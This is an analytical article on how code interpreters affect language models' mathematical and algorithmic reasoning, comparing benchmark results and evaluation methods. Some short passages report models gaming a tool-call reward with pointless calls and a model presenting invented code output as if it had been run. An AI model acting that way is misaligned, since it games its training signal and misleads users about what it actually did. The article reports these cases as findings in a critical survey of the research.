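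Multiplication is not one of these tasks. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), integer multiplication, division and sorting all lie within TC⁰. Circuit theory therefore doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying without writing anything down, yet models trained in the ordinary way fail at it even with four-digit factors. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that a proof that some setting of the parameters solves a problem doesn't show that training will find it.

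*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Lin and Xu's claim that a text-only model must use tokens for each step. It proves, to within logarithmic factors, the minimum number of written steps that various algorithmic problems require. The proofs cover transformers with hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring positions. Commercial models spread their attention more widely, so the proofs give the claim some support but don't establish it for the models in use.

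Later theory also suggests that the kind of tool matters. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies models that read text with fixed-size memory. A tool with finitely many internal states adds nothing that a larger model of this type couldn't do alone, but a tool that works as an unlimited tape makes the model as powerful as any computer. Lin and Xu argue informally that the same holds for memory outside a transformer's context window, such as files. On either account, an interpreter that can store data can add more than a calculator can.

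### Up to 256 attempts per problem

Lin and Xu tested their claims on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train a version with a Python interpreter, and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens. They then measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts on two AIME exams and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 especially hard competition problems. These are the scores with the interpreter and in text:

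| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024: tool / text | AIME 2025: tool / text | Omni-MATH-512: tool / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 72.3 / 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

The model with the interpreter outperforms the model without it at every k. On the AIME exams, the gap at the largest k is only two problems out of 30 on one exam and three out of 30 on the other, so the Omni-MATH results are stronger evidence. On Omni-MATH, 79 problems (15.4%) were solvable only with the interpreter, and 9 (1.8%) only without it.

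In practice, the tool-using model lost nine problems, but some of these losses may be bad luck. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred on average still has about an 8% chance of failing all 256 attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar turnover between a trained and an untrained agent on mathematics problems without tools. Each solved 84 problems, including three that the other missed. Luck must also explain some of the 79 gains, but it is unlikely to explain the net gain of 70.

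A larger doubt is whether the text model in the comparison had been trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version as well, but they label the models in their pass@k comparison "TIR (RL trained)" and "Qwen3 8B". Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, measured Qwen3-8B at 64.2% and 52.1% on the two exams before any further training, and at 66.1% and 56.1% after text-only reinforcement learning. The text scores above, 63.3% and 51.8%, are very close to the first pair, so the text model in the comparison probably hadn't been trained further. The match isn't conclusive, because the two teams sampled answers with different degrees of randomness.

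If the text model had no extra training, the table shows the combined effect of an interpreter and reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B in text and with their version of Lin and Xu's method, using the same 2,795 problems for both:

| Test | Trained in text (%) | Trained with interpreter (%) | Difference | Difference in Lin and Xu's test |
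|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 66.1 | 69.1 | +3.0 | +15.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 56.1 | 61.1 | +5.0 | +16.6 |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 81.4 | 84.6 | +3.2 | +7.8 |
| AIME 2025, pass@8 | 77.0 | 75.0 | −2.0 | +15.3 |

The differences are much smaller here, and one is negative. Li, Xu and colleagues' own training method, which also uses an interpreter, beat text training on all four measures, but by only 1.5 to 5.4 points. They used less than a third as many training problems as Lin and Xu, so weaker training may partly explain their smaller gains.

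The missing control probably matters less at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning in text raised accuracy on single attempts, but the untrained model solved more problems when given many attempts. Bai, Min and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with an interpreter. At 256 attempts, an untrained Qwen3-8B could therefore be a stronger baseline than a trained one. The gain of 79 problems may then be mostly due to the interpreter, but confirming this would require testing a trained text model with 256 attempts.

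*ReToolSQL* (2026) tested one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with and without training and with and without the tool, on 1,534 questions that it answered by writing database queries. The untrained model scored 69.7% without the tool and 71.7% with it. The trained model scored 70.1% and 73.7%. Training alone added about half a point and the tool alone added two, but together they added four, so part of the benefit appeared only when the model had both. An evaluator would therefore measure a gain from the tool of 2.0 points on the untrained model and about 3.5 on the trained one.

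Other controlled comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares models trained on the same data, with and without code execution, to judge other models' answers. Those with code execution were more accurate on reasoning, while those without it did slightly better on chat and safety. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents that work with images did not consistently do better when they called a tool and read its result than versions that kept only the format of the calls or only the results.

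### How the model used its interpreter

Lin and Xu wanted to know whether the interpreter helped only with calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 for how well it suited an algorithmic solution, based on the problem and an outline of its solution. The interpreter's advantage was largest on the highest-rated problems. But even on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter was about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts.

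They then read the model's solutions and identified three patterns of code use. In the polygon problem, the model reasoned in text until it had a question that a search could answer, then ran the search. In other solutions, it ran short programs to test a guess and revised the guess based on the output. When it already had a method, it used Python as a calculator, for example to work out the coordinates and distances in a triangle problem.

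Exploration may explain much of the gain on abstract problems. In one problem, the task is to find the largest number λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations built from them has a solution a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four numbers to 1 and got a candidate, √3. It then used Python to solve several other cases, which gave ratios |b|/|a| well above √3, and wrote a proof that every non-real solution has a ratio of at least √3.

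Lin and Xu call this last step a rigorous proof, but the claim is false. The equation z³ + 3z² + 3.25z + 1.25 = 0 has the required form, and its solution −1 + 0.5i has a ratio of only one half. The answer √3 is still correct, and the test checks only final answers. A low rating from Gemini means that the standard solution isn't a computation, but numerical experiments can still lead a model to the right number. The 9-point gain therefore doesn't show that the interpreter improved the model's abstract reasoning, and some of the gain may come from the extra training.

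The trained model tended to call Python late, after most of its reasoning. Lin and Xu expected earlier calls to encourage more exploration, so they added a small reward for them, but this made training collapse. When all eight attempts in a group are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out, as in GRPO. Only the bonus for early calls remains, and the algorithm divides it by its own spread, which makes it as large as the main signal. The algorithm therefore penalizes about half of the correct attempts only for calling Python later than average.

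In their revised method, ASPO (advantage shaping policy optimization), they first calculate a score A from correctness alone. For correct attempts that contain code, they replace it with

A + clip(δ(t − t̄)/L̄, −cA, cA),

where t is the position of the first call, t̄ is the average position in the group, L̄ is the average length of the responses, and the clip keeps the adjustment between −cA and cA. In the milder of two settings, δ is −2 and c is 0.7. Suppose a correct attempt has a score of 1 and calls Python 2,000 tokens earlier than average, in a group whose responses average 8,000 tokens. Its score rises to 1.5. A very late call could lower the score to 0.3, but never below zero, so the model is still rewarded for being right.

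With ASPO, the model first called the interpreter about 1,000 tokens into its response on average, down from about 4,000, and it made 3.3 calls per problem, up from 1.3. On the last problem of the 2025 AIME, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on the exam did not change measurably. Lin and Xu present this as evidence that the method is safe to use, but it also counts against their expectation that early exploration would lead to better strategies.

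They inspected many responses and found no calls made just to earn the bonus. Li, Xu and colleagues explicitly rewarded tool calls in their version of the method and often found pointless calls, such as a program with a single print statement. Their model averaged about ten calls per problem on the 2025 AIME, but with eight attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than the model trained in text.

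## Deciding when to run code and checking what comes back

Rewarding a model for calling its interpreter can lead it to write pointless programs. Many models have the opposite fault and work out in text what they could have computed in Python. Even when running code is the right choice, the program can be wrong, because an interpreter carries out instructions whether or not they fit the question. A user therefore depends on the model's choice of when to run code and on some way of checking the result.

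### Choosing between code and text

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) divides the decision to use a tool into three parts: whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the result, and whether the improvement justifies the call. An evaluator can judge a model's decisions by running the same tasks without the tool, with the tool every time, and with the model free to choose. If the model scores lower when free to choose than under either fixed rule, it is choosing badly.

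Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison for code. They gave six models up to 14 tasks, with more than 300 trials per task, and picked only tasks that a program can solve. These are some of GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

| Task | Text only | Program required | Interpreter, free choice | Interpreter, told to use code |
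|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Questions about letters in words | 71 | 100 | 89 | 95 |
| Planning a path | 44 | 71 | 54 | 46 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 | 63 |
| Lifting boxes (BoxLift) | 57 | 30 | 50 | 59 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| Who is lying? (Web of Lies) | 86 | 79 | 94 | 74 |

In the multiplication task, GPT-4o scored 16 points lower when it was free to choose whether to use code. It multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. Its errors came from numbers in between, which it multiplied in text although they were too long for it to do so reliably. GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 got every product right because they started using code at smaller numbers. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's errors to overconfidence in its textual reasoning.

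The goal of the Game of 24 is to combine four numbers into 24, and GPT-4o with an interpreter answered every question in text. Requiring a program made the results worse, because they also depend on the kind of program the model writes. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a search through the possible combinations. GPT-4o-mini was still reasoning in text. It guessed the formula (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, used Python only to check whether it equals 24, and guessed again when it didn't. A search would have found 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.

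Instructions had unpredictable effects. When Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues added the standard prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building systems of several models, GPT-4o solved 88% of the Game of 24 problems. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 13% of them and scored 1% on multiplication, compared with 100% on multiplication when it was required to write a program.

Code lowered GPT-4o's scores on several tasks even though a program could have solved them. BoxLift needs a program that checks constraints, looks for a good plan and simulates the outcome, and a mistake in any part can ruin the result. One such program ran in an endless loop, while the text answer to the same problem was partly right. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code restricted the model's reasoning on questions about dates. Code had helped Codex with such questions in 2022, so code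 can stop helping with a task once a model handles it well in text.

The reverse also happens as models become better programmers. On BoxLift, a planning task, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 56% in text and 86% when it had to write a program. It gained little from code on BoxNet, another planning task, where it scored 60% in text and 64% with code.

Asking the model which method to use did not solve the problem. In one experiment, a model first rated its confidence in text and in code, then used the method with the higher rating. With this procedure, o1-preview scored 38% on BoxLift, less than it scored with either method alone. A poor choice of method can't explain such a low score, so the extra instructions probably made the answers themselves worse.

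A more successful approach had the model answer once in text and once in code, then combine the two answers. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that task, then averaged across tasks. GPT-4o scored 88.2% with the combined method, 83.5% when it chose between text and code itself, and about 80% when it always used text or always used code. o1-preview, however, scored higher when it always wrote code (93.3%) than when it combined answers (90.2%). Combining also takes more computation, because the model has to produce two solutions and a summary.

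### Training the choice

The R1-Code-Interpreter project tried to teach models this choice across many kinds of problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, trained on 107 of them and tested on the other 37. These are average scores on the test tasks:

| Starting model | Text only (%) | Interpreter, before training (%) | Interpreter, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
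| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 18.3 | 20.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.2 | 38.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 44.1 | 44.4 | 72.4 |

Without training, the interpreter barely helped the largest model, and on the 107 training tasks it lowered the model's score from 40.8% to 35.9%. An evaluator who gave this model an interpreter without training it would conclude that code did not help, although training later raised its score by 28 points.

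Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o. After training on 6,500 of its solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.1%, and reinforcement learning added the remaining 12.3 points. To test whether extra training alone explained the gain, Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of text-only solutions and another on the same number of solutions written as single programs. Both improved less than the version that learned to mix text with repeated code runs.

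GPT-4o scored 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's interpreter on the same test tasks. The interpreter raised its score from 43.1% to 63.9% on tasks from SymBench, a collection of symbolic problems, but its score fell slightly, from 87.3% to 85.9%, on tasks from Big-Bench-Hard, which has more questions about language and everyday logic. Scores on some of the 144 tasks stayed at or near zero for the trained models too, which Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute to the limits of the underlying model.

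Commercial reasoning models now use their interpreters much more readily. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) let seven commercial models decide when to use their companies' own interpreters. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4 ran code for 99.8% of problems and GPT-5 for 73.7%, and reasoning models generally ran code far more often than the other models. These problems were chosen because code helps with them, so the rates could be quite different for a shopping bill or a mortgage. But Chen, Liu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 fails to use its interpreter when it should.

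### What a tool call costs

Calling a tool can lower accuracy even when the tool works. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They took 500 school word problems from GSM8K and made four more versions of each by adding related but useless sentences or rewording facts. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A distracting sentence might mention that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

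The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time to separate the possible causes. The last row of the table shows an additional test in which the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem, regardless of the model's request.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in the format for tool calls, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
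| Tool calls that return a useless placeholder | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the correct answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

The differences between the first four rows add up to the total effect:

total effect = cost of format + cost of calling + gain from execution.

For GPT-4.1-mini, this gives −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points. A working calculator therefore made up for much of the loss from the calls, but the model still did worse than in plain text.

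The total is more reliable than its split into the effect of calling the tool and the effect of getting the real result. A model that calls the tool to compute a sum and gets a useless placeholder may do worse than a model that never made the call, and that harm becomes part of the measured effect of calling. Returning the real result then shows up as a gain, even though part of it only undoes the harm. With a different placeholder, both effects might be smaller and the total would be the same.

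Most of the calculator's benefit also came on problems that the models could already solve in text. GPT-4.1-mini used a working calculator to correctly answer 780 questions that it had got wrong with the placeholder, but it solved 744 of these with an ordinary chain of thought. That leaves only 36 of the 2,500 questions where the calculator helped the model solve something it could not solve in text.

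The distracting sentences were not the main cause, since on the original problems GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% in text and 75.4% with the calculator, a larger gap than the average over all versions. The harness is a more likely explanation. It required the model to begin with a tool call, and Qwen3-32B made only 1.05 calls per problem on average, although many problems need several steps. The most common failure was stopping before the calculation was complete. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added a small program that could make the model continue and reflect before answering, Qwen3-4B's score on a held-out part of the test rose from 50.6% to 74.9%. This recovered three quarters of its deficit, but a similar change recovered only about 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

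Even when the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini gave a different answer to almost 18% of the questions.

The experiment required models to call a calculator on problems they could nearly always solve in text, so it doesn't show that a freely used interpreter would lower accuracy on harder calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which models lost access to a tool. Two reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, had solved one step of a long problem by running a program. They then continued without an interpreter, with the program and its output still in view. With no way to run the program, neither model got more than 0.4% of the answers right, even when it could revise them.

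Financial costs also vary between models. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) had coding agents repair real software using only a tool that runs code. Compared with the cheapest alternative, this restriction cut the cost of OpenAI's Codex agent by 19.9%, because the agent could combine several operations in one call. Claude's cost rose by 14.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

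### A wrong program that runs

An error message at least shows that something has gone wrong. Mistakes in formalization are more dangerous because the program often runs normally and prints a reasonable number. Suppose a firm hires a projector from 3 March to 17 March, both days included, at 85 euros a day, and asks a model for the total price. The model writes:

```python
from datetime import date
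start = date(2026, 3, 3)
end = date(2026, 3, 17)
days = (end - start).days
print(days * 85)
```

The program prints 1190, but the correct price is 1,275 euros, because the hire covers 15 days and subtracting the dates gives only 14. Python did the arithmetic correctly. The number also looks right, since two weeks at 85 euros a day costs 1,190 euros, so a busy user would probably accept it.

Running the program again will print 1190 every time. Asking the model to solve the problem again may not help either. If it usually subtracts the dates, most of its new programs will contain the same mistake, and a majority vote will select the wrong price. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that repeated sampling reduces random variation between answers but can leave a systematic error unchanged. They add that several models working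 together may also share the same error.

### Having the model check itself

A model can also use the interpreter to test its own answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, asked GPT-4 to do this on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They first varied how much code it could use. Allowing one program raised accuracy by 6.9 points over no code, and removing the limit raised it further. They attribute the additional gain to writing code in short pieces and correcting the solution when an output contained an error or made no sense.

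That process can repair a program that crashes, but it may miss a flaw in the reasoning behind one that runs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues therefore told the model to verify its final answer with more code. The result can be "true", "false" or, if the model found no good way to test the answer, "uncertain". If it is "false", the model revises the solution and can check it again. Otherwise, it gives its answer.

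The results also changed how they counted votes over several attempts. For each candidate answer a, they calculated

score(a) = w_T · T(a) + w_U · U(a) + w_F · F(a),

where T(a), U(a) and F(a) count the attempts that gave answer a with a check that came out true, uncertain or false. The weights w_T, w_U and w_F normally decrease in that order. Take weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and suppose five attempts at the bakery problem give 62 three times, with failed checks, and 74 twice, with successful ones. A plain majority would choose 62. The weighted vote gives 62 a score of 0.6 and 74 a score of 2, so the correct answer wins.

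GPT-4 without an interpreter scored 42.2% on MATH, and GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7%. With verification and weighted voting, Code Interpreter reached 84.3%. This 14.6-point increase can't all be attributed to verification, because voting over several attempts often raises accuracy by itself.

Some models later learned to check their work without being told to. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not reward verification separately, yet during reinforcement learning their model began using code to test its answers in a substantially larger share of its solutions. Such checks can miss errors when the model misunderstands the problem. The check in the puzzle with nine lettered blocks may have missed an illegal move. Similarly, a model that believes a hire from 3 to 17 March lasts 14 days could write a check that confirms 1,190 euros.

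### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

A model with an interpreter can also reach the right answer without a good argument for it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia": the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, when asked for the smallest value of an expression, it may try many numbers in Python and report the smallest result without showing that no other number gives a smaller one. Using code for an exact calculation inside a complete argument does not count as myopia.

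Researchers had a language model pick out 1,679 competition problems for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. They tested seven commercial models on 1,000 of these, with and without an interpreter. GPT-5 then judged pairs of solutions by the same model, with the two solutions in random order. It looked for errors in logic, unsupported assumptions, invalid strategies and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, and chose the solution with fewer errors. The comparison included only solutions with correct final answers, so that it would measure the reasoning and not the result.

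| Model | Accuracy without interpreter (%) | Accuracy with interpreter (%) | Judge preferred the solution without interpreter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
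| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

The paper's summary reports accuracy gains of up to 19.3 points with a code interpreter and says that solutions without tools win up to 41.5% more often, but these results come from different models. The 19.3-point gain came from o4-mini, and the judge slightly preferred that model's solutions with the interpreter. The 41.5% figure came from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without the interpreter and 41.4% with it, but that model became less accurate with the interpreter. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain in accuracy, and the judge's preference for solutions with code was clearest for that model. The table therefore doesn't support a simple tradeoff between right answers and good reasoning.

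The average preference of 52.4% is small, and some of the results could be chance. If both solutions in a pair had to be correct, GPT-4.1 contributed at most 246 pairs, and a share of 54.4% among so few is compatible with no real preference. The results for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 are harder to explain by chance. All the results depend on GPT-5's judgement and don't show what human mathematicians would prefer.

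Two other measurements are consistent with the average. Solutions written with an interpreter left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without one, although this measure also counts steps as missing when a solution uses a different valid method. A separate model trained to grade individual steps gave lower marks to solutions with code, but its marks are questionable because it rated GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning far above GPT-5's.

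Arithmetic errors became less common with an interpreter, but errors in logic, assumptions and strategy became more common in nearly all the models. The more often a model ran code, the more often the judge preferred the text-only solution it gave for the same problem. Problem difficulty can't fully explain this trend, since the judge compared solutions to the same problem, but problems that invite trial and error may lead models both to run more code and to write weaker arguments.

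Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model themselves and found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Because they chose these solutions for signs of weak reasoning, the rate among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

A one-sentence instruction to treat code only as a source of hints made GPT-4.1's arguments slightly better. The judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of pairs, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of stronger and weaker solutions worked better. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of pairs, and accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%, a gain of only six problems.

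Code can also improve explanations. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) had o3 solve abstract puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When the puzzles were images, access to Python made both the answers and the stated rules more accurate, probably because the model could use image-processing software. When the puzzles were text, additional reasoning helped more than Python.

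Weak reasoning matters more when the user wants a general formula than when they want a single number, such as the price of a hire. The user can accept a correct number without a proof, but a formula that holds in every case the program tried may fail in the next one.

### Checks a user can apply

The most general check is a second formalization, a new program that solves the problem in a different way. For the projector, the user could ask for a program that goes through the calendar and adds 85 euros for every day of the hire. It would print 1275, which differs from the first program's result, so at least one program must be wrong. The model should write the new program from the original question, in a fresh conversation, so that it does not copy its earlier approach.

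Agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the model misreads 5% of problems in a way that affects both programs, and each program also has its own 5% chance of an unrelated slip. If slips never produce the same wrong number, the programs agree only when neither contains a slip, and the answer they agree on is still wrong 5% of the time because of the shared misreadings. More programs of the same kind would not lower this figure, but having a person reread the question might.

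A quicker check, which needs no second program, is to run the same code on a small case with an obvious answer. For example, a hire from 3 March to 3 March, both days included, lasts one day and costs 85 euros, but the program above prints 0. For a formula in n, the user can work out the answers for n = 1, 2 and 3 by hand. Unusual inputs such as zero, equal dates or an empty list often reveal counting mistakes.

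Substituting an answer back into the question is a useful check when the answer is easier to test than to find. At the interest rate of about 12.65% found in the savings problem, 20,000 dollars grow in three years to about 28,591 dollars with compound interest and 27,590 with simple interest. The difference of 1,001 dollars matches the 1,000 in the question, apart from rounding. The user has to put the answer back into the question rather than the program's equation, because if the model had used four years by mistake, its wrong answer would still satisfy that equation.

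If a product shows an execution log, users can check it to see whether any code ran. A model can write a program and a believable output without an interpreter, as the one in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* did, so a sentence such as "I ran this in Python" doesn't prove that any code ran. The harness produces the log by recording the code it received and what the interpreter returned.

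A user who opens the log should compare the last output with the final answer, since GPT-4.1-mini often replaced a correct result with a wrong one. The few lines that turn the question into code are also worth reading. In the projector program, the mistake is in the line that counts the days, and a reader who doesn't know Python could still ask whether the count includes the last day.

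## Comparing scores with and without an interpreter

Evaluators want to know how much an interpreter changes a model's results overall. The gain from tools measures this only if the scores with and without them are comparable, and even then it is easy to misread. Companies often turn on several tools at once, so the gain may not come from the interpreter alone, and a gain of a few points can mean a great deal on one test and almost nothing on another.

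### A fair pair of runs

In a fair paired test, the interpreter is the only difference between the two runs. Everything else has to stay the same:

| Keep the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer version may simply be better |
| Problems | One set may be easier than the other |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise pass@k |
| Token budget | Longer answers can raise a score without any code |
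| Harness and instructions | Better memory or clearer prompts can also raise a score |
| Scoring | One grader may accept answers that another rejects |

The token budget needs the most care. The evaluator should count everything the model writes, including its code, plus whatever the interpreter returns. A short program can replace thousands of tokens of written calculation, so the interpreter looks more valuable under a tight budget than under a generous one. Running both conditions at two budgets shows how much the budget affects the difference in scores.

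The instructions for the runs with and without an interpreter must differ slightly, because the model has to know it has one. Some models also choose badly when they can decide whether to use code, as GPT-4o did when it multiplied medium-sized numbers in text. A third run, in which the model must use code, shows whether bad choices are reducing the measured benefit.

Using the same problems in both runs also makes the result more precise. Suppose a test has n problems, and the model solves b of them only with the interpreter and c only without it. Then

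gain = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In Lin and Xu's test on 512 competition problems, b was 79 and c was 9, which gives a gain of 13.7 points with a standard error of 1.7 points. An evaluator who knew only the two totals and treated them as results from separate sets of problems would get a standard error of 2.7 points. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which problems are in the test. It doesn't correct for flaws in the comparison, such as a text model that has had less training.

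### Points and errors removed

On the 2025 AIME, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% with Python. That is a gain of only 6.8 points, but the model had only 7.3 points left to gain. If b is now the score without tools and t the score with them, both in percent, then the share of errors that the tools remove is

(t − b)/(100 − b).

With an interpreter, o4-mini's error rate fell from 7.3% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 93%. The exam has 30 problems, so the average number of wrong answers fell from about 2.2 to 0.15.

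On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The 8.4-point gain is larger than o4-mini's, but it removes only 19% of the errors.

Error reduction can mislead too, especially when scores are low. A model that improves from 2% to 10% has eliminated only 8% of its errors, but it solves five times as many problems. The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which isn't true if the answer key has mistakes. Anthropic had to correct some reference answers in RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. With one wrong answer in a key of that size, a perfect model would score 96%. A model that improved from 88% to 96% would have eliminated every error it could, but the formula would give an error reduction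 of only 67%. Publishing the scores both with and without an interpreter is therefore best, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

OpenAI's warning that a computer makes the AIME easier also applies here. Every answer on the exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, and many problems ask for a count or a smallest value, so a short loop can sometimes find what a student has to derive. Comparing o4-mini with and without an interpreter is fine, but the 93% comes from an exam written for people without computers, and another kind of test could show a much smaller effect.

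### Published pairs

Two independent projects offer comparisons in addition to the companies' own. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for 44 kinds of task, from sorting lists to Sudoku, so that models cannot have seen the exact problems before. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares single answers to logic puzzles with "agentic" runs, in which the model can check its progress and make corrections.

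| Model and test | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Errors removed (%) | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 93 | Python |
| Claude Opus 5, Humanity's Last Exam | 56.3 | 64.7 | 19 | Web search, page retrieval, code execution, code that calls other tools |
| Claude Fable 5, same exam | 56.5 | 63.9 | 17 | Details in an earlier system card |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same exam | 49.8 | 57.9 | 16 | Details in an earlier system card |
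| Claude Opus 5, ArXivMath | 90.8 | 91.3 | 5 | Not specified |
| GPT-5, BeyondBench | 67–70 | 84 | 46–51 | Probably code execution and solvers |
| GPT-5-mini, BeyondBench | 66–69 | 82 | 41–46 | As for GPT-5 |
| GPT-5-nano, BeyondBench | 38–46 | 82 | 67–71 | As for GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2, Pencil Puzzle Bench | 27.0 | 56.0 | 40 | Repeated checking |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Pencil Puzzle Bench | 28.6 | 33.3 | 7 | Repeated checking |

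Only the first row is clearly a test of Python alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same million-token limit with and without tools. But the tools included web search, and many of the questions depend on specialist facts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from code. Separating the two effects would take four runs: one with neither tool, one with search alone, one with code alone, and one with both.

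ArXivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Opus 5 attempted 49 of them four times each under both conditions, and answered 178 of 196 attempts correctly without an interpreter and 179 with one. The same model also scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools. Tests like these leave a strong model almost no room to improve with an interpreter, and their results are weak evidence about harder or longer calculations.

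The table gives ranges for BeyondBench because Srivastava and colleagues report how far accuracy declines without tools (16.81%, 15.86% and 43.95% for the three models) but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original score. With tools, GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, came within two points of the largest, but without them it fell more than 20 points behind on either reading. An evaluator who tested the models only in text would not see that GPT-5-nano is nearly as good as the largest at these tasks when it has tools.

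The rows from *Pencil Puzzle Bench* need more caution. Opus 4.6 attempted the same 84 puzzles in both settings, and its percentages correspond to 24 and 28 solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain for GPT-5.2 is much larger, but the two scores may not cover the same puzzles, because the benchmark's breakdown for that model compares single answers on 300 puzzles with agentic runs on 30. An agentic attempt also cost $9.74 on average, so the extra reasoning may have helped as much as the checks did.

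### What else can separate two scores

A model accessed through a company's website may have tools that the company doesn't mention. Published rankings can also mix scores obtained with and without tools. GPT-5 leads the main BeyondBench table with 83.6%, but according to a note below the table, the GPT-5 family used tools. Without them, GPT-5 scored 67% to 70%. If o3 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B also worked without tools, their scores of 80.4% and 76.0% would place them ahead of GPT-5 under the same conditions.

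The model answering the questions can also change during a test. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computing tasks, safety filters passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in 26% of the trials. If a filter reacts more often to code than to text, the score with an interpreter may partly reflect the fallback model's performance.

A better harness can sharply raise a score even when the model stays the same. With a better harness, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of buffer overflows to 71%.

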